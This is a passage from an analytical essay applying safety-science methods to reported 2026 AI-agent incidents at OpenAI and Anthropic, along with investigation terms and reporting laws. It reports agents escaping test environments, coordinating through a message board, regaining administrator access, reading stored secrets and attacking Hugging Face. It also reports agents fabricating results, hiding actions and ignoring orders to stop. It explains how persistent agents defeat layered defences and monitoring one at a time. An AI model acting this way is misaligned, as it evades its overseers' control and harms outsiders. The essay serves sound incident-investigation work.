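One outside partner built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and each was misconfigured in a way that left internet access open. A careless partner may not be the whole explanation.

However, Anthropic had decided how much to rely on that supplier. Anthropic wrote in its August account that it had largely depended on a single defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic hasn't published its sampling rate, but if reviewers had read one run in ten at random, they would have had about a 48 per cent chance of missing all seven runs involved in the four incidents (0.9⁷).

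Anthropic also wrote that its internal security was not a contributing factor. This is true in the narrow sense that the models didn't have to break out of Anthropic's systems. An AcciMap would still place the dependence on one defence and the limited monitoring at the level of Anthropic's management. The published accounts don't establish whether anyone at Anthropic checked the partner's environments before using them.

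According to the August account, by spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were arising faster than staff could assess the warnings. In April, Anthropic judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, so it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. But it largely overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners.

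Rasmussen warned that a safety campaign works only while it continues to counter the pressures of ordinary work. Anthropic's campaign was intensive, but it mostly addressed areas other than the partner's internet access. The backlog is good evidence of the workload pressure in Rasmussen's model, but it affected training environments, so it can't explain why the partner left internet access open.

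There is less evidence of such pressure at OpenAI. The company describes its old controls as a balance between security and researchers' need for software packages and browsing. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blames a combination of internal shortcomings and models that improved faster than expected. Nothing published shows that cost or a deadline influenced the advice on 27 June or the restart on 7 July. An investigator could ask the on-call staff what they thought a pause would cost and whether they had the authority to order one.

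### Normalisation of deviance

Commentators often explain ignored warnings as the normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a process in which a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers and managers studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan found that most of the people involved were following the rules as they understood them.

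The OpenAI record shares some of these features. Staff saw agents doing something they should not have done, nothing terrible happened right away, and the work continued. Agents had also crossed smaller boundaries long before. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's models uploaded files to public hosting services in October and January without asking the user.

But normalisation requires people to see the departures and come to accept them. The engineers Vaughan studied knew about the damaged seals and discussed them flight after flight. At OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the messaging at all, and nothing published shows that the on-call staff in June knew about the observations in May. OpenAI disclosed the October and January uploads only in September, and Fried and Sabin do not report when staff first learned of them. Poor communication therefore explains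 the published facts at least as well as a gradual lowering of standards.

Anthropic's human reviewers, who sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments, are a closer match for normalisation, but they may just have been overloaded or worn down by too many false alarms. Internal messages could settle the question for either company. Messages in which staff wrote that agents always did this and it had never mattered would be strong evidence of normalisation.

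### Blameless review and accountability

Investigators will see such messages, and hear candid explanations of them, only if staff are willing to talk. Many software companies therefore hold a blameless review after a failure, a practice that Etsy and Google helped to popularise in the 2010s. Nobody is punished for an honest mistake, so people have less reason to hide one. Staff reconstruct what happened, assuming that their colleagues acted reasonably given what they knew. They then agree on repairs and make someone responsible for each.

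The main worry is that if every error is blamed on the system, nobody has to answer for it. It is more serious when a company has harmed outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the tests, and an assurance that OpenAI has learned a lot does little to make up for the intrusion.

Defenders reply that people can be held to account without punishment, by having to explain what they did and put it right. Most versions of the practice, including the "just culture" that aviation developed, still allow punishment for recklessness or sabotage. A common test is whether another competent person with the same training and information would probably have done the same. If so, dismissing the first person is unlikely to prevent a repeat, because their replacement will probably make the same choice.

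This reply works well for an on-call engineer, but less well for senior managers, who control the training, staffing and information that the test takes for granted. OpenAI's report refers to staff by role instead of by name, though it doesn't describe itself as a blameless review. It attributes the advice of 27 June to on-call staff but doesn't identify who approved the restart or who decided where to concentrate the monitoring of reasoning, so the most junior decision is the easiest to see.

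A review can leave out names and still record which role took each decision, at every level of the AcciMap. If it leaves out the roles too, readers will blame whoever is visible. *Learning from safety science* (Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues, 2023) finds this pattern in cybersecurity, where organisations often blame a breach on one employee's bad click. It summarises the general problem as "what you look for is what you find". Blameless review is worth keeping as a way to get honest evidence, but a company that has harmed others needs a separate process for compensation and discipline.

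### The new rules and how to test them

OpenAI is now setting severity levels for model misbehaviour and clarifying which teams must respond and who can stop the work. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false.

The events of 19 July show how this could help. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, a pause would have come at 13:03.

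The time limit might not have helped on 27 June, though, because staff believed the alert was real but judged that it didn't require a pause. The severity levels matter more in a case like that. OpenAI plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours that can trigger escalation.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI intends to disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other companies, will take longer. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be complex, so the firm deadlines don't cover the most serious incidents. Short deadlines can also lead to hasty explanations, as Anthropic's did in July. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes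 investigating, which would help if the notice gives the facts and leaves the causes for later.

Anthropic has asked partners that test its models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Partners should verify before every evaluation that the environment is properly closed, confirm that the task has a solution, state what is in scope and monitor the run as it happens. These rules address the known flaws directly, provided someone checks whether partners follow them.

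Incident counts are a poor measure of whether such changes work, because serious incidents are rare and better monitoring will raise the count at first. Drills are more useful. A company could plant realistic warning signs at random times and measure how often staff pause the work within the limit. It would have to keep running the drills, since even twenty successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic could test its partners by sending them an environment with a deliberate but harmless misconfiguration.

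If staff order a pause whenever they are unsure, some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. A company that reports no unnecessary pauses in a year probably has staff who wait until they are certain. It should also record what happened to the people who ordered unnecessary pauses, because others will notice if a colleague's career suffered.

Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them. For an AI company, this could mean showing research teams how often their agents try to leave the permitted environment, and what share of runs the monitors cover. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

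That coverage is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, who thought the effort looked genuine but expected that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. A company under pressure could save a lot by slightly reducing its monitoring. Publishing the coverage every month, including the weeks before a major release, would make such reductions much easier to catch.

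## Where linear causal models fail

Reason, Rasmussen and Leveson all wanted investigators to look past the last person who made a mistake. But Leveson thinks Reason's Swiss cheese model repeats a fault of older methods, because it still treats an accident as a sequence of events or failed barriers, each leading to the next. Critics call this a linear causal model. An investigator who uses one may list every flaw correctly and still miss how the flaws combined.

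### The critics' arguments

The sociologist Charles Perrow illustrated the problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984) with an everyday example. You have a job interview, but someone has left the glass coffee pot on the burner and it has cracked. You lose time making coffee another way, rush out and lock your keys inside. You have lent the spare key to a friend. Your neighbour's car has broken down, and a labour dispute has stopped the buses, so everyone is looking for a taxi and you can't get one. None of these mishaps is serious, and you had a backup for most of them, but the dispute removed two backups at once. Perrow argued that in a nuclear plant such interactions are too numerous for designers to foresee and can spread too fast for operators to stop. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

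Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the first event in a chain is an arbitrary choice, since an analyst could always add an earlier one. The choice matters a lot when analysing the attack on Hugging Face. If the chain starts on 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, it begins with a software flaw, and the obvious repair is a patch. If it starts on 8 May, it begins with a task that no agent could finish. It could also start with the decision to train a model for persistence.

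Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, doubts that investigators should always look for something that malfunctioned. People constantly adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have, and work usually succeeds because of these adjustments. In his view, failures happen when several of these adjustments combine badly. The persistence of OpenAI's research model fits this description. OpenAI considers the ability to work for long periods crucial for complex tasks, but an investigator can't simply list persistence as a defect to remove because the same trait that helps with those tasks also kept agents probing their surroundings when a task had no solution.

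Sidney Dekker, Paul Cilliers and Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr argue in *The complexity of failure* (2011) that a complex system has no single true description, so investigators should collect several accounts of an accident, including ones that conflict. They add that the system has changed by the time people examine it. Their argument is a good reason to compare accounts but not to accept them all, because some are false, such as the claim that Anthropic runs Cursor.

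Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). All eight used complex linear models, in which latent conditions and unsafe acts combine but causes run in one direction. Investigators tended to find causes that reflected their manual's assumptions, and those causes then became the list of things to fix. The same could happen with AI incidents. Ezell and colleagues base their framework on a "chain of causes", but one of their examples is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, where several changes may have done harm only in combination.

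The Swiss cheese model also can't show defences wearing away. Safeguard's *pure reason* notes that Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one of the slices, but still describes the model as a static metaphor. Rasmussen's model of work drifting towards a boundary shows gradual change better.

### The defence of Reason's model

Reason answered some of the criticism in a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, written with Jean Pariès and one of the critics, Hollnagel. As Underwood and Waterson (2013) recount in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, the three described an accident as a combination of factors from different levels of a system, and said that Reason never meant the order of the slices to imply that each failure causes the next.

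Reason conceded that no crucial experiment could refute the model, but said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. This is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, but it also means the model can't be evidence of how a particular accident happened.

The Swiss cheese picture confuses people even as a teaching aid. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) describes a survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable using it. Only 30 per cent recognised that a hole could be an active error, and about half thought the arrow through the holes led to an error rather than an accident.

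Larouzee and Le Coze still defend the model, partly because its critics concentrate on the simple drawing from 2000. A 1995 version, which Reason soon abandoned, had two separate paths to failure and two-way feedback arrows, which make it look much more like Leveson's diagrams. Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some critics have commercial motives, since safety researchers often sell consulting based on their own methods. Reason did this too, through a company he ran with the nuclear engineer John Wreathall, so the point doesn't favour either side.

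The best reply comes from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. Leveson had described the Swiss cheese model as a new version of a 1930s theory that compared accidents to a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins answers that the two use different ideas of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas a hole in one slice is necessary for the accident but leads to it only in combination with the other holes.

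Hopkins also uses this distinction to answer Dekker, who doubts that investigators can learn much by looking back, since the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators need to find conditions that somebody can change and that would have prevented the accident had they been different, which doesn't require predicting the future. He defends hindsight for this purpose because it reveals things that the people involved could not have known. That seems right as long as nobody uses the findings to judge those people.

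Hopkins is less convincing on whether barriers fail independently. Leveson, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, complains that in Reason's model "independence of the barriers is assumed". Hopkins accepts that real barriers often depend on one another, but doesn't consider this a fault of the model. Yet the picture shows no connections between slices, so it doesn't prompt an investigator to look for them.

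### Several methods on the same accident

Researchers have tried to settle the dispute by applying rival methods to the same accident. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter used AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to analyse the Mangatepopo gorge tragedy in New Zealand, in which six students and their teacher drowned during a guided walk. The results differed significantly. They recommended using AcciMap with added lists of the kinds of failure common in the field under study, which would make maps of different accidents easier to compare.

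Underwood and Waterson studied the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg, in the north of England, which killed one passenger. The train ran over a set of points (movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another) whose connecting bars had failed. A manager had volunteered to combine two inspections, partly because staff were scarce and track access was limited, but forgot to check the points. The maintenance records wrongly showed that the inspection had taken place.

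Researchers analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and a modified Swiss cheese model that Australia's transport investigators use. They concluded that all three methods took a systems approach. STAMP reflected systems theory more clearly, while the other two made the findings more concise to present. They considered the Swiss cheese model still a workable choice.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Salmon and colleagues stressed differences in the results, while Underwood and Waterson mainly asked whether each method covered the whole system. The Grayrigg comparison is a weak test of Lundberg's claim because all three analyses relied on the same official report, whose investigators had already decided what evidence to collect. In a stronger test, separate teams would investigate the same accident, each using a different method and conducting its own interviews.

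There is also little evidence that one method is more dependable than another. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared AcciMap, CAST and the newer AcciNet, and found no meaningful overall difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own work. A companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, concluded that such methods need more research before people can use them with confidence.

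### FRAM and a refund agent

Hollnagel's own method is FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists it among four widely used systems methods, alongside AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS. But HFACS comes directly from the Swiss cheese model, which Ebert and colleagues class as linear, so researchers disagree about which methods are linear and which are systemic.

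An analyst using FRAM begins with how the work normally gets done and divides it into functions. A function is something a person, organisation or machine does, and it can have six aspects. The table describes one function of an imaginary agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

| Aspect | Meaning | For the function "issue a refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A request that the agent has accepted |
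| Output | What the function produces | A payment and an entry in the order record |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The order record shows no earlier refund |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The payment tool and money in the shop's account |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The refund rules in the system prompt, and staff approval above £200 |
| Time | Any timing that affects it | The shop promises a decision within ten minutes |

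The analyst then asks how each function varies on an ordinary day, and how a variation in one affects the others. The shop's order record usually updates within a minute of a refund. Some customers write again if they have heard nothing after about five minutes. During a sale, the update takes twenty minutes. A customer whose £60 refund has already been approved writes again after six minutes. The agent checks the record, finds no refund and pays a second time. The amount is too small for staff to review.

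The slow update and the customer's second message would each have been harmless without the other. The agent followed its rules both times, and customers probably like it for its quick decisions. Hollnagel calls this kind of interaction functional resonance, by analogy with small vibrations that reinforce one another. A good repair would be to make the payment tool refuse a second refund on the same order, which would work however late the update was.

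A Swiss cheese analyst could also have found this problem by treating the out-of-date record as a hole. FRAM's advantage is that it leads the analyst to ask about such connections before anything has gone wrong. But with 30 functions, there are 870 ways for one to affect another directly (30 × 29), and FRAM does not supply probabilities to show which matter.

FRAM requires a description of normal work, which may be easier to produce for agents than for people. In a hospital, it takes weeks of observation, whereas an agent's ordinary successful runs are already in the logs. Investigators who read only the failed runs can easily mistake behavior that is also common in successful runs for the cause of the failure.

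### An agent that searches for gaps

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in a system's defences line up largely by chance, which is a poor assumption when an agent is trying to get past those defences.

Suppose three defences each let through one attempt in ten. If an agent must pass all three in a single attempt, it has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding within 60 attempts (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). If it can instead keep its position after passing each defence and work on the next from there, it needs 30 attempts on average and has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through within 60. The defences are equally strong and fail independently in both cases.

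The second case is realistic for software, because a gap often stays open until somebody closes it and agents can leave material for one another. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access on 19 July with material that earlier agents had left behind. The company warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately.

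OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective, and argues that a group of agents would then have to defeat all of them simultaneously. Independent controls are useful, but agents that keep their progress between attempts can defeat them one at a time. Rebuilding the environment and revoking credentials after each run would help prevent this.

Searching also gives the defenders more chances to notice it. In the example, about 27 of the 30 attempts fail. An alarm that detected only one failed attempt in twenty would still go off at least once about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁷). Even a fairly weak alarm is therefore valuable, provided that someone stops the run when it sounds, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June.

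An investigator can still use Reason's model to record which defences failed. For these reasons, though, multiplying the defences' failure rates is not a valid way to estimate how likely an agent is to get past all of them.

### Failures between agents

Groups can also behave in ways that tests of individual members would not predict. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what they believed was another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

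Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar effect in AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. Teams could act less safely than a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the difference. Agents in a team made fewer checks and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably fix this.

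Counting each extra reviewer as another slice in the Swiss cheese model can seriously overstate the protection it adds. If one agent working alone misses 20 per cent of errors, two independent reviewers should together miss 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if each becomes less careful because the other is there, and misses half of the errors, together they miss 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5), which is more than one agent misses alone. A developer who tests each reviewer separately would not find this problem.

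An investigator looking for the agent that failed would probably blame whichever one handled the work last. The repairs that worked in the study changed the team, either by naming one agent as safety lead or by having a coordinator publish a safety specification for everyone. A manager could adopt these ordinary measures without any theory of complex systems. The theory is useful mainly as a reason to test the whole team.

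### The search for one decisive error

Some researchers are trying to automate the search for the agent at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made its decisive error. The definition is precise:

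The decisive error is the earliest step at which correcting one agent's action would turn the failed run into a success.

The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Later methods did better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) had a language model infer a hidden cause, propose a correction and predict whether it would have prevented the failure. This found the right step in about 47 per cent of logs from automatically generated systems and 29 per cent of those from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures labelled by replaying runs with corrections or by planting errors, and reported that it outperformed much larger general-purpose models.

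Higher scores don't remove the definition's assumption that correcting one step is enough. Suppose one agent copies the wrong exchange rate into a financial report and another leaves out a month of sales. Correcting only one error still leaves the report wrong, so by this definition the run has no decisive error. An annotator who has to choose one will probably choose the first or the more obvious. Hopkins's test has the same weakness, because neither error was necessary for the failure.

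If a failure required two errors, correcting either one would have prevented it, and the definition attributes the whole failure to the earlier error. That may be convenient for debugging, since a developer needs only one working fix. But it is misleading as an explanation of harm, because the later error may be more common or much easier to prevent.

### Two conditions and their shares of the blame

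Another invented case shows what happens when people try to divide responsibility. A company's agent removes unused files from storage. Its instruction may be clear or vague, and its credential may be narrow or may also reach live customer data. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent deletes something important.

| | Narrow credential | Broad credential |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instruction | 1% | 2% |
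| Vague instruction | 2% | 40% |

The rate is 1 per cent with neither flaw and 40 per cent with both, an excess of 39 percentage points. Replacing the vague instruction alone reduces the rate to 2 per cent, which removes 38 of those points, or about 97 per cent of the excess. Replacing the broad credential alone has the same effect. If each flaw's share of the blame is the harm that removing it would prevent, the shares add up to about 195 per cent.

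There is no mistake in the arithmetic. Most of the harm belongs to the combination, and the size of that part is

40 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 37 points.

If the effects had been additive, the rate with both flaws would have been 3 per cent. Fixing either flaw removes the other 37 points, so either repair can be credited with all of them.

The same numbers can support opposite arguments. The team that issued the credential could show that broad access adds only one point of risk when the instruction is clear, and the team that wrote the instruction could make the same defence. A developer who tested each flaw separately before release would probably approve both, but an investigator who started from the incident and removed one flaw at a time would find each one essential.

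The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100 per cent by averaging each flaw's contribution over every possible order of removal. Here, a flaw accounts for 38 points if it is removed first and one point if it is removed second, so each flaw gets 19.5 points, or half. This may be a fair way to split a bill, but it is a bad guide to repairs. Someone who read "50 per cent" would expect one repair to leave half of the excess harm, when it would leave less than 3 per cent.

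The opposite pattern is also possible. If either flaw alone produced a rate of 40 per cent and both together produced 41, removing just one would lower the rate by only one percentage point. An investigator who changed one thing at a time would conclude that neither flaw mattered much, even though together they caused nearly all the harm.

### OpenAI's "rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour in July to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks in the evaluation, models that persisted over long periods, and messages that led other models away from their goals. "Confluence" suggests something like the 40 per cent cell in the table, where several conditions had to be present together.

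"Rare" is harder to accept, because the three conditions did not occur independently. The suspected impossible tasks were a fixed part of ExploitGym, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. The messages were partly a result of the other two, because agents that were stuck and did not give up had a reason to ask for help. Once OpenAI ran that model on that test many times, all three were fairly likely to occur together.

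Something similar had happened in the May training runs. The combination may still be rare across all of OpenAI's evaluations, but the company gives no figure. The word "unexpected" is easier to defend, at least for the leaders who did not understand the message board.

It is unclear whether the three conditions multiplied one another's effects. OpenAI reports the effects of task difficulty and longer reasoning separately, but not the rates for each combination. Rates for hard and easy tasks, each with short and long reasoning, would show whether these two effects only add up. Removing access to the message board would test the third condition.

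The same report's section on security gives another list of causes: unexpected coordination among the agents, previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect network routes. Only communication between agents appears on both lists. Each section's specialists found the causes they can repair, much as Lundberg and his colleagues would have predicted. Neither list includes the decision on 27 June to let a run continue.

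### What repeated runs can repair

The best defense of the older methods is that an agent's run can be repeated. Investigators can resample the incident with and without each latent condition, and can vary several conditions together. Air accident investigators can't repeat a crash this way, so they have to argue about what would have happened.

For the storage agent, 50 runs in each of the four cells would be enough. The combined effect of 37 points would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the whole range would be well above zero. Ten suspected conditions have too many combinations to test them all, but investigators could test each condition alone and in every pair with 56 versions of the task (one with no conditions, 10 with one and 45 with two), or 2,800 runs at 50 each. They would miss any effect that needs three conditions at once.

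Such experiments answer much of the criticism. They reveal interactions that a chain of causes would hide, and they can show that two flaws are each sufficient, which testing one flaw at a time can't. They also partly answer Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, because a developer that has saved the model's weights can run the same model again in a copy of its earlier situation. If two accounts of an incident predict different rates, investigators no longer have to treat them as equally good.

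But the investigators still choose which conditions to vary. A team of prompt engineers could run a well-designed experiment on twelve wordings and never think to change the credential. Adding people with other specialities would probably help more than adding runs. Experiments also don't settle where an explanation should begin, since a rerun can start from any saved point.

Investigators mostly cannot re-create staff decisions either. They can run a drill to see how people respond to a similar alert, but the staff who handled the one on 27 June now know what followed.

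Groups of agents are an intermediate case. Rerunning one agent with a saved copy of the message board tests how that agent reacts to the messages, but not how the messages came to be there. To test that, investigators would have to rerun the whole group, and a run of 1,200 agents that influence one another counts as only one observation of the group. If ten such runs passed without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about one run in four (at a rate of 26%, the chance of ten runs without an attack is 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

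## Who investigates, with what access and under what law

Outside investigators can test a latent condition only if the terms of their inquiry give them access to it. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each invited METR to investigate, on very different terms. Both invitations were voluntary, because no specialist agency had the power to demand an inquiry.

### Six days at OpenAI

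METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. Three people were to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR takes no payment for such assessments but accepts free use of a company's models, which Wijk and colleagues valued at about $400,000 in this case.

The investigators got better evidence on their return visits. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can show how agents attacked but not what share of them did, because the search was more likely to find transcripts of attackers. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack.

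The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The inquiry left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and how OpenAI had responded.

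Those excluded areas contain many of the latent conditions that OpenAI later described, including the faulty training tasks and the messages agents exchanged in May. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had learned to collaborate in training, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. The investigators could not follow this up because training was out of scope. Their report therefore gives a strong account of what the agents wrote but little information about where this tendency came from.

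The dates also weakened evidence from inside the window. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of the servers to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from after 13 July, so they couldn't check whether any agent had done so, though they thought it unlikely.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some background on how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they identify, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot verify this assurance, but most company reports offer less.

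The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on companies for future invitations faces the same pressure, however honest they are.

They also depended on OpenAI for their tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved, did much of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's act was plainly malicious. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, but using one would probably have required OpenAI to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

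### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 9 September, Anthropic announced broader terms for an inquiry into its four incidents. The initial agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic wrote that it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

| Where a latent condition might lie | Terms at OpenAI | Terms at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reasoning in the incident | About 1,300 raw transcripts | Transcripts of all four incidents |
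| Earlier or later events | Nothing before 26 June or after 13 July | Transcripts from outside the incident window |
| Staff decisions | Conversations with nine researchers, mostly about the agents and the data | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training | Out of scope | Not settled by the announced terms |

The third row may matter most for identifying the organisational causes. An on-call engineer who can speak freely could explain why a pause seemed unnecessary, and no agent transcript will contain that explanation. Anthropic had already found its January incident while gathering records for METR. It also published the full transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of that case.

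The eight weeks, counted from the announcement, ended in early November. In late November, METR's list of updates included no report on the Anthropic incidents. However, the list was incomplete, because it omitted the August report on OpenAI. METR and Anthropic may also have extended the work.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's safety claims on much narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples missing from the public version that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

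Abdullahi (2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and gave METR, an AI safety evaluator, employee-level access to its systems. An investigator with that access can look for records that nobody thought to offer. But Anthropic still grants the access and could withdraw it, so the arrangement gives METR more information but not more independence.

### What METR thinks an investigation needs

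METR published its own proposal on 28 July, one day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Under the proposal, investigators would ask which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and whether the models deceived people, colluded or would have done something worse elsewhere. They would also examine the causes by asking whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fixes would address its source.

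To answer them, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- run language-model classifiers over training data, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For a deeper inquiry, METR adds ablations, in which a developer retrains a model without the suspect data. Six of OpenAI's seven questions closely match questions in the proposal, but they come almost entirely from the first group. The investigators also could not run the main model.

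METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The OpenAI inquiry seems best understood as that first stage. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood employee covered part of what the inquiry had left out. They spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. No comparable work has appeared on how the behaviour arose in training.

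The proposal draws on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a large amount of non-public information. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some got out of test environments or gained access they should not have had, while others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

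Forty-four cases across several companies make it hard to blame the problem on one careless developer. They don't provide a rate, because the number of cases found depends on how many runs each company had and how thoroughly anyone searched them.

### How few incidents anyone investigates

Most harm by agents gets far less scrutiny than this. In June 2026, AI Investigations, a website of resources for people who investigate such cases, had three case files and had found no published formal investigation of any of the cases. One of the three is the Replit deletion of July 2025.

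In another case, from February 2026, an agent built with the OpenClaw software deleted much of the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta, despite an instruction not to act and repeated orders to stop. The usual explanation, that the software lost the instruction when it shortened the agent's conversation history, comes from the director, and nobody else has examined the evidence. In the third case, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody has reliably identified who was running the agent.

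Three files are a small, hand-picked sample, but little has been published elsewhere. The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries are exceptions, as is the UK AI Security Institute's account of an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. In each case, an organisation with skilled staff and complete logs chose to publish.

A small company often loses its evidence within minutes, because shutting down an agent can erase its working memory. AI Investigations advises responders to revoke the agent's credentials, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and kill the process only as a last resort. It notes that no standard exists for preserving an agent's session. The advice is sensible as long as revoking credentials is enough to stop the harm.

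### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

As of December 2026, several laws require companies to report serious AI incidents, but they differ in which incidents count as serious and how much explanation companies must give.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Causal analysis | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread harm | The provider must investigate, but by no set method | Generally no |
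| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A signatory's most capable models are involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Doubtful for pure research models |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm of specified kinds, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None | Yes |
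| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | None | Largely as in California |

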